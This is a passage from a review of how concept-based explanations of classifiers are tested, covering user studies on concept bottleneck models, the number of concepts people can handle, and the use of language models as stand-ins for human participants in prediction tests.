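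Recent work has mostly automated the search for unknown shortcuts. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a system that examined skin photographs in which coloured calibration patches tend to accompany harmless growths. Without any hint about the patches, the system produced concepts such as "green circular patch". *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) and *ConceptScope* (2025) also use concepts to look for unknown shortcuts, and both score their methods against known answers. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent to investigate a classifier by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising its ideas. These systems could suggest the shortcuts that TCAV needs someone to suspect before it can test for them, but their tests do not show whether a person would understand the network better as a result.

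Studies with people are rarer. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants explored a news article classifier for 30 minutes through automatically extracted features, looking for those associated with its mistakes. The task was deliberately open-ended and used text instead of images.

The closest recent test on images is *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025). Six graduate students looked through the concepts of networks that base their decisions on a list of concepts, and marked those that seemed spurious. The researchers then retrained the networks to rely less on the marked concepts. Accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds pictures rose from 71.9% to 79.4% for one type of network and from 25.8% to 51.9% for another, so the students must have marked many of the right concepts.

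But they were told to look for shortcuts and given the wolf on snow as an example, so they were closer to Adebayo's warned group than to the unsuspecting engineer. The study also had no group that searched for the shortcut without concepts. Such a group might have done well with bird pictures, since someone who has just read about wolves on snow will probably check the background first.

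## Models that reason through named concepts: what users learn from them

The six graduate students searched for shortcuts in concept bottleneck models. These models score a picture on a list of concepts, then compute the label from those scores alone. Unlike the concepts that CRAFT and ACE find, these are built in and named, and users can change a score to see how it affects the label.

Several recent studies suggest that people make somewhat better decisions with a model that reasons through named concepts than without one. Researchers have rarely tested whether these people could predict what the model would do.

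### From scores to a label

A bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, is usually a deep network that turns a picture x into concept scores between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The second, f, is usually a weighted sum that turns the scores into a label, so that label = f(g(x)).

Suppose a model for wolves and huskies has three concepts and outputs "wolf" whenever the total is above zero. Someone gives it a photograph of a husky on snow, and the first part misses the dog's curled tail:

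| Concept | Weight towards "wolf" | Score | Contribution | Score after the user's change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | +2.0 | 0.9 | +1.8 | 0.9 | +1.8 |
| Long muzzle | +1.5 | 0.4 | +0.6 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| Curled tail | −3.0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| Total | | | +2.1, "wolf" | | −0.6, "husky" |

The user can see the tail, so she changes its score to 1, and the label flips to "husky". Researchers call such a change an intervention, and it can also serve as an experiment. If she instead leaves the tail score unchanged and sets snow to 0, the total falls from 2.1 to 0.3. The label is still "wolf", but most of the evidence for it is gone, so she has found the model's snow shortcut without a photograph of a husky on grass.

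The weighted sum is easy to follow, but the first part is still an ordinary neural network, and its scores may not mean what their names suggest. The "long muzzle" score might go up whenever there is snow. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) tested models on photographs of 200 bird species. One model named the right species 83.2% of the time, but only 15.3% of the concepts it marked as present were there. Another was right less often (77.5%), but 53.8% of the concepts it marked were present. For a cactus wren, the more accurate model marked 27 concepts as present, and only two were correct. The model does compute its label from the scores, but anyone who took the concept names at face value would get a wrong idea of what it responds to.

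### Doctors and card players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how people work with bottleneck models. In the first, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten photographs, each showing either a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). They saw the model's label and its scores for concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", and could change the scores with sliders. One group also saw heatmaps.

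In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack, in which a player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. From the second game on, a model suggested each move. There were eight groups of 13 people. Half of the groups had a model that picked the right move 98.9% of the time in tests, and the other half had one that managed 81.3%. The groups also differed in what they saw besides the suggested move. The table leaves out the groups with heatmaps and gives the share of moves that matched a published strategy guide:

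| What players had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, concepts and sliders, which they used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Move, concepts and sliders, which they did not use | 86.6% | 75.7% |

Players who saw concepts chose better moves than players who saw only the suggestion (p = 0.042). This p-value is from a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give p ≈ 0.08. People who used the sliders did not do significantly better than people without them (p = 0.27).

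Even if the gain from concepts is real, the players may not have understood the model any better. One of the concepts was the total of the player's own cards, so players who saw it had less arithmetic to do. They seem to have learned only a limited amount about the model. Players with the accurate model could have got nearly every move right by always following it, but none of the groups given that model came close. They may have preferred their own strategies or not noticed how good the model was.

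Furby and colleagues used agreement with the model as a measure of trust. Among card players, agreement was 86.7% when they had moved a slider and 77.1% when they had not. But moving a slider can produce a new suggestion, and the researchers counted a match with either the old suggestion or the new one as agreement, which makes agreement easier. When only the model's original suggestions are counted, agreement was 76.7% with a slider moved and 77.1% without. Players could also move the sliders until the model suggested the move they already wanted to make.

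The doctors showed the opposite pattern. They agreed with the model's original label in 65.6% of the cases where they changed a score and in 81.8% of the others. The model was right on 70% of the photographs, so Furby and colleagues conclude that using the sliders brought the doctors' trust closer to the level the model's accuracy warranted. A simpler explanation is that doctors used the sliders when they already disagreed with the label. Agreeing about 70% of the time with a model that is right 70% of the time is also useful only if doctors agree with it when it is right. Doctors who had used the sliders made hardly more accurate diagnoses (78.6%) than doctors who had not (78.0%).

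The evidence that users came to understand the model is indirect. Nearly half of the doctors' 93 changes and two thirds of the card players' 243 looked like exploration, because people tried intermediate values or changed the same score more than once. Users also made fewer changes as they went on. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that users had formed an idea of how the model worked, but acknowledge that some may have lost interest. Only 14 of the doctors' changes altered the label, so much of what the doctors could have learned was that their changes had no effect on it. The study could easily have tested prediction in the card game by dealing players a hand, hiding the model's suggestion, and asking which move it would recommend.

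### Better decisions with emails and sparrows

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment on decisions. They analysed answers from 705 people, of whom 363 sorted emails as fraudulent or legitimate and 342 sorted photographs of two similar sparrow species. Each person judged ten items without feedback. The model was right on eight of them and used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Coloured boxes showed which concepts the model had detected, and one group could click a box to switch its concept on or off.

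| Correct decisions | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

With emails, every kind of help raised accuracy significantly. With sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone. In both tasks, people who saw concepts did not do significantly better than those who saw only the label. The sparrow comparison with people working alone may understate the benefit, because the researchers excluded far more people from the group without AI for failing attention checks, which probably left the more careful ones.

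Concepts did make people less likely to repeat the model's mistakes in the email task. When the model's label was wrong, people who saw concepts they could not change were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). In the sparrow task, users changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049). But the groups are then no longer random, because the least active people have been removed from only one of them. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference with emails, so motivation is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. That is a fair point, though effort may matter more with unfamiliar birds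 than with emails, which people read every day.

None of these figures measures what users knew about the model. Someone who spots a striped chest that the model missed has learned something about the bird, and can correct the box without knowing how much stripes affect the model's prediction. The display may also teach people which features separate the two species, just as the heatmaps of leaves may have taught people to classify leaves.

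### Judging whether the model is right

Panousis and Marcos came closer to asking about the model itself. They showed each of 50 participants the concepts that various models had used to classify 30 bird images. A number beside each concept gave its contribution, in green if the concept supported the model's label and in red if it opposed the label. From these concepts alone, participants judged whether the model had classified the bird correctly, on a scale from −2 ("I'm almost sure it's WRONG") to 2 ("I'm almost sure it's RIGHT").

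The purpose was to check a new score for bottleneck models, called Clarity:

Clarity = 3SPA / (PA + SA + SP)

S is the share of concepts that the model leaves unused for a picture, P is the share of the used concepts that are present in the picture, and A is the model's accuracy. Clarity is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is low if any of them is low. For the model that was right 83.2% of the time with mostly false concepts, S was 0.837 and Clarity was about 0.33. For the model whose concepts were true more often, S was 0.966 and Clarity was 0.72.

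Clarity correlated closely with people's average ratings (0.97 across eight models). The share of concepts that were actually present correlated almost as strongly by itself (0.94), and with only eight models the difference means little.

The researchers aptly call the average rating "trust", since it does not depend on whether the judgements were correct. Suppose two models are each right on 15 of 30 pictures, and people rate the first model +1 every time and the second −1 every time. The trust scores are 1 and −1, but in both cases people have judged correctly half the time. To find out whether concepts help people recognise a model's errors, the researchers would have to compare the ratings of pictures the model got right with the ratings of those it got wrong, and they do not report this comparison. Across the eight models, the correlation between trust and accuracy was −0.47, which is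 not significantly different from zero and gives no sign that people trusted the more accurate models more.

Panousis and Marcos argue that users cannot reliably tell whether a model is right when Clarity is low. The average ratings do not test this claim, though it may well be true, since users can infer little from a list of false concepts. Even a user who correctly judges that the model is wrong cannot predict its output from that alone, because with 200 species there are still 199 possible labels.

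### Explanations left on the screen

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, asked people to predict a model's outputs for text rather than images. Their method, ECO-Concept, finds concepts in text without human labels and computes its output from them. The study used 20 beer reviews, which the models sorted into positive and negative, and 20 news articles, which the models sorted into four topics. The 24 participants first classified the texts themselves. They then predicted the model's output for each text with one method's explanation in view. They also rated their confidence.

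| | Beer reviews: correct | Beer reviews: confidence | News: correct | News: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

Participants made these seemingly impressive gains with a display that showed each concept's contribution to the possible labels. In the husky example, they would see +1.8, +0.6 and −0.3 towards "wolf" and could tell that the model had said "wolf" because the positive numbers outweigh the negative one. This is label leakage, since participants could work out the answer even if the concept names were nonsense words.

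The beer review results fit this suspicion. Sun and colleagues chose texts on which every model was right 80% to 90% of the time, so a person who always named the correct label would have predicted at most 90% of the outputs. With ECO-Concept, people predicted 98.3%, so they must have foreseen most of the model's errors. That would be remarkable if they did it by understanding the model, but they may have just read the answer off the display. Giving some participants the same contributions with the concept names blanked out would show how much the names added. Hiding the explanations during the test, as Colin and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

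The order of the two rounds is a separate problem. As in the 2016 husky study, everyone first worked without explanations and then saw the same items again with them. In this experiment, the question also changed, from classifying the text to predicting the model's answer. A participant who correctly called a review negative in the first round might switch to "positive" in the second simply because the question was now about a model that makes mistakes. Reversing the order for half of the participants would not work with the same texts, because people would remember the explanations. The experiment needed either new texts for the second round or a separate group that answered the same question twice without explanations.

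The comparison between methods is less exposed to the order effect, since people saw every method's explanations in the second round, but it rests on few answers. The percentages are consistent with 60 answers per method and dataset. If so, ECO-Concept beat Cockatiel by one answer on the beer reviews and two on the news. Explanations can also reveal the predicted label to different degrees. A method whose contributions point firmly to one label will score better on this test than one whose contributions nearly cancel out, even if both describe their models equally well.

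### How many concepts people can handle

The husky example has three concepts, but real explanations can be much longer. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes an explanation of the label "bedroom" with 37 concepts, among them +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and, less obviously, +1.3 for sky. Some methods use more than a thousand concepts. The researchers proposed a limit of 32, based on an experiment with 125 people from Mechanical Turk.

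Participants saw a photograph of a scene and ticked the concepts they could find in it. The screen showed explanations for four possible labels and updated each label's total as participants ticked concepts. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each label instead of concepts.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present that people found | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | none to find |
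| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Correct predictions of the model | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and missed more of them, but their predictions hardly changed. People shown 32 concepts missed nearly half, but the rest were probably enough to base a prediction on. People shown 8 concepts did better than those shown example pictures by less than five percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance with 25 people in each group.

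The prediction figures also provide little evidence of what people learned. In the concept groups, participants ticked the concepts they saw, and Ramaswamy and colleagues counted the label with the highest total for those concepts as the person's prediction. They used only photographs for which correct ticks would produce the model's actual label. The result therefore depends on how well people recognise objects such as sinks and armchairs, because the computer works out the label from their ticks. Unlike the readers of the beer reviews, these participants had to identify the concepts themselves, so the screen did not give them the answer outright, but they never had to apply a rule to a new picture without help.

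The limit of 32 is therefore based on the time people needed, the concepts they missed and what they preferred. When asked to weigh simplicity against how many of the model's outputs an explanation gets right, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Nobody did the ticking task with 64 concepts, and performance did not drop sharply at 32, so the limit is better read as a rough guide to people's patience than as a threshold beyond which they stop understanding.

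Later researchers have mostly adopted the limit without testing it. Bogani and colleagues cite it as a reason for using only six concepts, and Furby and colleagues for putting theirs in a scrollable list, but neither group compared shorter and longer lists. Panousis and Marcos showed people up to 70 concepts at a time. Once they took Clarity into account, the share of unused concepts had no detectable relation to trust, although eight models are too few to rule one out. It is still unknown whether people predict a classifier better after studying five concepts than after studying fifty, though for the husky classifier one concept, snow, would be enough.

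### Why ratings do not answer the question

Many recent papers test concept explanations on people without asking them to predict anything. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) showed 39 volunteers a picture, the model's label and the top concepts behind it. The volunteers rated from 1 to 5 whether the concepts were visible features, whether they faithfully described the image, and whether they had a causal relationship with the label. The full version of the researchers' method got the best ratings.

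High ratings of this kind show that an explanation is readable and sounds sensible, but it can still be wrong about the model. The question about causes can even lead volunteers to give an accurate explanation a low rating. Snow does not make an animal a wolf, so a sensible volunteer would rate "snow" low as a reason for "wolf", although someone would need to know about the snow to predict the 2016 classifier's answers.

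The odd-one-out task that Fel and colleagues used for CRAFT is also common. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations* includes a text version. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people looked for the odd picture out and also named concepts. This is more demanding than a rating because there is a right answer. People who cannot recognise a concept will also struggle to use it. But someone can recognise snow and still not know whether it counts towards "wolf" or "husky", or whether the model uses it at all.

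In studies that collected both ratings and performance, the ratings often did not match how well people did. Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher ratings went with better predictions. In the beer reviews, people predicted 80.8% of the outputs correctly without any explanation and 96.7% with Cockatiel's explanations, but they felt less sure of themselves with the explanations. In the sparrow study, people who actively changed concepts made the most accurate decisions, but they were less inclined than people who saw only the label to agree that the system could beat a human novice.

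After the card game, Furby and colleagues gave all the players a questionnaire about the quality of the explanations, with statements such as "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality". Players who had seen the accurate model's concepts gave an overall score of 0.78 out of 1. Oddly, players who had seen only that model's suggested moves, with no explanations, gave 0.74.

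## Language models as stand-ins for human participants

Prediction tests with people get more expensive with every method a researcher wants to compare. The VisionLogic study needed 465 people for five conditions on three tasks. Researchers also can't reuse a participant for the next explanation, because someone who has worked out the snow rule cannot forget it. Some researchers therefore replace the participants with a language model, a program like ChatGPT that reads text and writes a reply. It starts afresh with every request.

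In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used this idea to compare concept explanations of text classifiers. They ran 24,560 experiments with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for about $7. At the $1.40 rate Colin and colleagues paid, hiring one crowd worker per experiment would have cost about $34,000.

### What the simulator sees

The classifiers sorted short biographies by profession, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. For each experiment, the researchers picked 40 texts, 20 that the classifier had labelled correctly and 20 that it had labelled wrongly, and divided them at random into two sets of 20. The language model, which they call the simulator, then goes through three phases:

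1. **Initial phase.** The simulator reads a description of the task and the names of the classes. In some versions it also gets a global explanation, which lists the most important concepts for each class.
2. **Learning phase.** It reads 20 texts with the classifier's outputs. In some versions, each text comes with the concepts that contributed to its output. Other versions skip this phase.
3. **Evaluation phase.** It reads the other 20 texts, without outputs or explanations, and gives a label for each.

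The concepts come from methods like CRAFT's, which represent each one as a list of numbers, so Poché and colleagues had to put them into words. Their simpler method lists the five words that activate the concept most. Their other method uses OpenAI's o1 model to generate labels with example sentences, then gives each concept the label whose sentences activate it most. Plus and minus signs show how strongly a concept counts for or against a class, and the prompt leaves out concepts with less than 5% of the total importance.

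One prompt for the biographies included these concepts:

| Words that activate the concept most | Counts towards |
|---|---|
| surgeon, neurosurgery, surgery, surgeons, surgical | surgeon |
| dentistry, dentist, dental, tooth, teeth | dentist |
| patel, bangalore, delhi, nagar, india | dentist |
| paris, mit, france, vincent | surgeon, physician |

The third row looks like the same kind of shortcut as snow, since it suggests that the classifier treats Indian names and places as evidence for "dentist". Someone who knew this might correctly predict that the classifier will mislabel an Indian surgeon. But one test text in the same prompt describes a doctor at a dental clinic in Rajdanga. The simulator answered "dentist" for this text, which it could have done from the word "Dental" alone.

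The score is prediction accuracy, as in the tests with people, with no division by a baseline:

acc(Ψ, s, m) = E[1{Ψ(x) = f(x)}], averaged over the test texts x

Here f(x) is the classifier's output and Ψ(x) is the simulator's answer after it has seen explanations from method m in setting s. The expression in curly brackets equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise, so 13 matches out of 20 give a score of 0.65.

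### From scores to a ranking

A score of 0.65 means more with ten professions than with two sentiments, so Poché and colleagues compared methods only within the same setting, with the same texts, classifier and type of prompt. They then treated each setting as a ballot and counted the votes with Copeland's method, a voting rule based on pairwise contests:

rank(i) = |M| + 1 − (number of methods j for which P(i, j) ≥ 50)

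P(i, j) is the percentage of settings in which method i beats method j, with ties counting half, and |M| is the number of methods. Every method ties with itself, so with seven methods, a method that scores at least 50% against each of the other six gets rank 7 + 1 − 7 = 1. The size of a lead doesn't affect the rank, so one point counts as much as thirty.

The researchers compared five ways of finding concepts. NMF is the non-negative factorisation that CRAFT uses. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that describes each text with a few patterns from a large set. ICA looks for patterns that vary independently, while PCA and SVD capture as much information as possible in a few patterns. The researchers also tested a condition that used the classifier's own activations as concepts.

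| Rank with GPT-4o-mini | All settings | Biographies | IMDB reviews | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SAE | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| ICA | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Raw activations | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| No explanation | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| PCA | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| SVD | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

NMF also ranked first in a smaller set of experiments that used two of Google's Gemini 1.5 models as simulators. The plain lists of five words worked better than the labels from o1, which did worse than no explanation on half of the datasets.

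However, the table does not show that the results depended on whether the simulator could see the real class names. When it could, its scores were about the same with and without explanations, and Poché and colleagues suspected that it was ignoring the concepts. Explanations clearly helped only when the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", so the better methods' lead over no explanation comes mainly from those experiments.

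*CRAFT* reports a prediction test of concept explanations with people. Poché and colleagues overlooked it when they wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had run such a test before, which is odd because one of them, Picard, had co-written *CRAFT*.

### Solving the task instead of predicting the classifier

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues repeated the experiment with new classifiers and newer simulators in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026). Poché is the lead author of both papers. The team drew 50 sets of texts for each task instead of five, used Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9B as the main simulator and repeated the key comparisons with three others.

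SAE, ICA and a variant of NMF again beat no explanation, and PCA and SVD again came near the bottom, but SAE ranked first instead of NMF. The differences were very small. With class names visible, SAE beat each of the other concept methods by 0.013 to 0.018, or one or two texts in a hundred.

The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation, LIME's weights for individual words and reasons written by a language model. For three of the four simulators, average scores stayed between about 0.64 and 0.68 whatever the prompt contained. Concepts generally raised these scores by 0.01 to 0.03, more than the other explanations did. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower with every kind of explanation than with none.

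A simulator that received only the task description and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's outputs, still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. This is surprising because the classifier was wrong on half of the texts. For 100 texts, the arithmetic is as follows:

| | Texts | Matches from always giving the correct label | Matches needed for a score of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 50 | 50 | at most 50 |
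| Classifier wrong | 50 | 0 | at least 20 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 70 |

To reach 70, the simulator had to give the same wrong answer as the classifier on at least 20 of the 50 errors (40%), and on more if it missed any of the texts that the classifier got right. It did this without seeing any of the classifier's outputs.

This is probably because the same texts mislead both the classifier and the simulator. If a physician's biography mostly describes operations, both may answer "surgeon". Some of the "errors" may also be sensible answers to texts that the dataset mislabels. Making the classifier wrong on half of the test items, as Colin and colleagues did with the huskies, therefore stops people from scoring well by knowing the correct labels, but they can still score well by making the same mistakes as the classifier. This is less of a worry with huskies, since few people would mistake a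 husky for a wolf because of the snow.

The simulators failed differently on the IMDB film reviews. Given only the class names, each identified the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time, but they matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of the reviews, whatever the prompt contained. Even when the prompt included 20 examples, about half of them classifier errors, the simulators still labelled the reviews by their actual sentiment, much as the people in the cats and horses study looked for the animal.

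Other results fit the same account. Across all datasets, any two prompt types produced the same answer on 77% to 90% of texts. The quality of the concepts also made little difference. For one group of professions, SAE described "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while SVD offered only "Scholarship", "Professor" and similar words as evidence against it, yet both methods scored 0.712. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator could not easily solve the task alone.

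Scores generally went down when Poché and colleagues told the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even where it disagreed. The original ConSim prompt leaves out the aim of reproducing another program's mistakes. It opens with "You are a classifier" and asks for the class of each text.

They add that their results do not prove that the explanations go unused. A simulator may give the same answer after being told that dental words count towards "dentist" because its first answer already reflected that link. It may also ignore explanations that would have helped. The scores look the same in both cases, although only the second would be a failure of the simulator. Testing a classifier with a planted shortcut could distinguish the two, because the explanation would then contain information that no reader could guess from the class names. Neither paper reports such a test.

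### When the explanation gives away the hidden names

Hiding the class names was supposed to stop the simulator from solving the task directly. Suppose a classifier sorts biographies into surgeons, dentists and physicians, but the simulator receives the labels Class_0, Class_1 and Class_2 instead of those names. It can infer that someone who replaces knees is a surgeon, but without examples or explanations it can't match "surgeon" to a label, so its guesses will be right about a third of the time.

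Suppose an explanation gives "surgeon" as the main concept for Class_0. The simulator then answers "Class_0", and can do the same for every other surgeon it recognises. It has learned nothing about how the classifier works, because the explanation would be the same whether the classifier relied on surgical terms or on mentions of Paris. If the simulator could score 0.7 with the class names visible, this explanation could raise its score from 0.33 to 0.7 just by revealing those names.

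To measure the problem, Poché and colleagues built exactly this explanation, which they call classes-as-concepts. With the names visible, it improved on no explanation by only 0.002. With the names hidden, it improved the score by 0.138 and beat every real method. SAE, the best of them, came 0.022 behind, so its own gain was about 0.116. (These gains are smaller than in the example partly because most of the prompts without explanations still included labelled texts, from which a simulator can work out some of the names.)

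This is a form of label leakage. Hiding the explanations during the test does not prevent it, because they have already revealed what each class means, and that information applies to every new text. Banning the class names from the explanations wouldn't be enough either, since "scalpel" reveals "surgeon" almost as well. Any honest explanation of a competent classifier will probably mention surgery somewhere under "surgeon", so some leakage is unavoidable. Methods should therefore be compared with an explanation that only leaks the class names. On average, none of the methods tested did better than that.

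Poché and colleagues recommend including such a baseline whenever the names are hidden. They also recommend including many classifier errors and choosing new or difficult tasks that a language model cannot easily solve from what it already knows. Finally, they suggest using several simulators, preferably strong ones, reporting each one's results separately, and repeating the experiment often enough to get stable estimates of the differences. Their own simulators had at most 15 billion weights and did not reason step by step before answering, so they were much weaker than the leading models of 2026. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, or they might simply be better at solving the task.

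### Do simulators answer as people do?

ConSim's main evidence that simulators resemble people is a study by Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*. They gave seven language models the tasks from an earlier experiment that compared two kinds of written explanation. The people in that experiment had predicted whether an app would judge a driver to be over the alcohol limit, or a chemical to be unsafe. The best models reproduced six of the nine statistical conclusions, including all those about predictions, but did badly on questions about confidence.

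*ConSim* calls this a high correlation with human performance, which is too generous. Six out of nine was the best result among seven models, and it covers a single human experiment that the models may have seen in training. Poché and colleagues are more cautious in their limitations, acknowledging no proof that people would rank the concept methods in the same order.

Other evidence from the same period is stronger but narrower. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) showed people a language model's answer to a question, along with its written explanation, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.486, almost as high as people's agreement with each other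 (0.504). GPT-3's was 0.339. But the participants had passed an exam and were following a strict rule to decide whether the explanation logically implied an answer. This suggests that GPT-4 could read an explanation much as careful people do. It does not show that a language model learns a classifier's behavior from examples the way people do.

A more recent comparison used the same kind of question and found a large gap between people and language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. In the same role, a stronger language model gained about 15 points on average and a weaker one gained about 31. The language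 model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, while coin tosses would match 50% of the time.

The comparison of gains is not quite fair, however, because the language models could decline to answer, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong prediction. In one typical condition, explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy from 48% to 81%. Most of this gain came from answering more questions. The share it answered rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 84% to 88%. The volunteers had to answer every question, so they could not gain in this way, but explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. In both groups, explanations seem to have increased confidence much more than skill.

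A simulator with the wrong scores might still put explanations in the right order. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers that can still show which of two rooms is warmer. If μ is people's average score with an explanation and ε is the simulator's error for that explanation, the order of explanations i and j is sure to survive when

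|ε(i) − ε(j)| < |μ(i) − μ(j)|

In the 2023 husky results, full CRAFT scored 12 points higher than Grad-CAM. A simulator would be certain to keep that order if its errors for the two methods differed by less than 12 points. For CRAFT's ranked concepts alone, the limit would be 2.3 points. Simulated scores for most concept methods differ by even less, so if people's scores are equally close, a slight bias towards one method could reverse the order. Leakage creates such a bias because some explanations give away more than others. Checking how much the errors differ also requires people's scores, which the simulator was supposed to replace.

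Kenny and colleagues tested 14 language models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, on five experiments originally run with people. In one, healthcare professionals used three kinds of explanation to improve a classifier. Twelve of the 14 models ranked the explanations in an order that correlated positively with the human ranking, but the confidence interval lay entirely above zero for only five of them. Half of the possible orders of three explanations correlate positively with the human ranking. None of the five experiments asked people to predict an image classifier's output, and Kenny and colleagues do not expect simulated participants to replace tests with people.

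For now, a simulator's score is weak evidence of how much an explanation helps people, and a difference of one or two points between methods is not enough to choose between them. Simulators are more useful for checking an experiment before anyone pays participants. If a language model can predict most of a classifier's outputs from the class names alone, people probably can too, and explanations can then do little to improve their predictions. VisionLogic's developers might have noticed the problem with the otters and beavers if they had run a check like this using a model that can read images.

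It is also unclear how far this applies to the husky task, because both of Poché's studies used only text classifiers. Their simulators received each concept as a short list of words, whereas people who use CRAFT interpret a set of image crops. A vision-language model could look at the same crops, but nobody seems to have compared one with people on this task. Such models also rely on backgrounds, so a simulator might call a husky on snow a "wolf" without having learned anything about the classifier.
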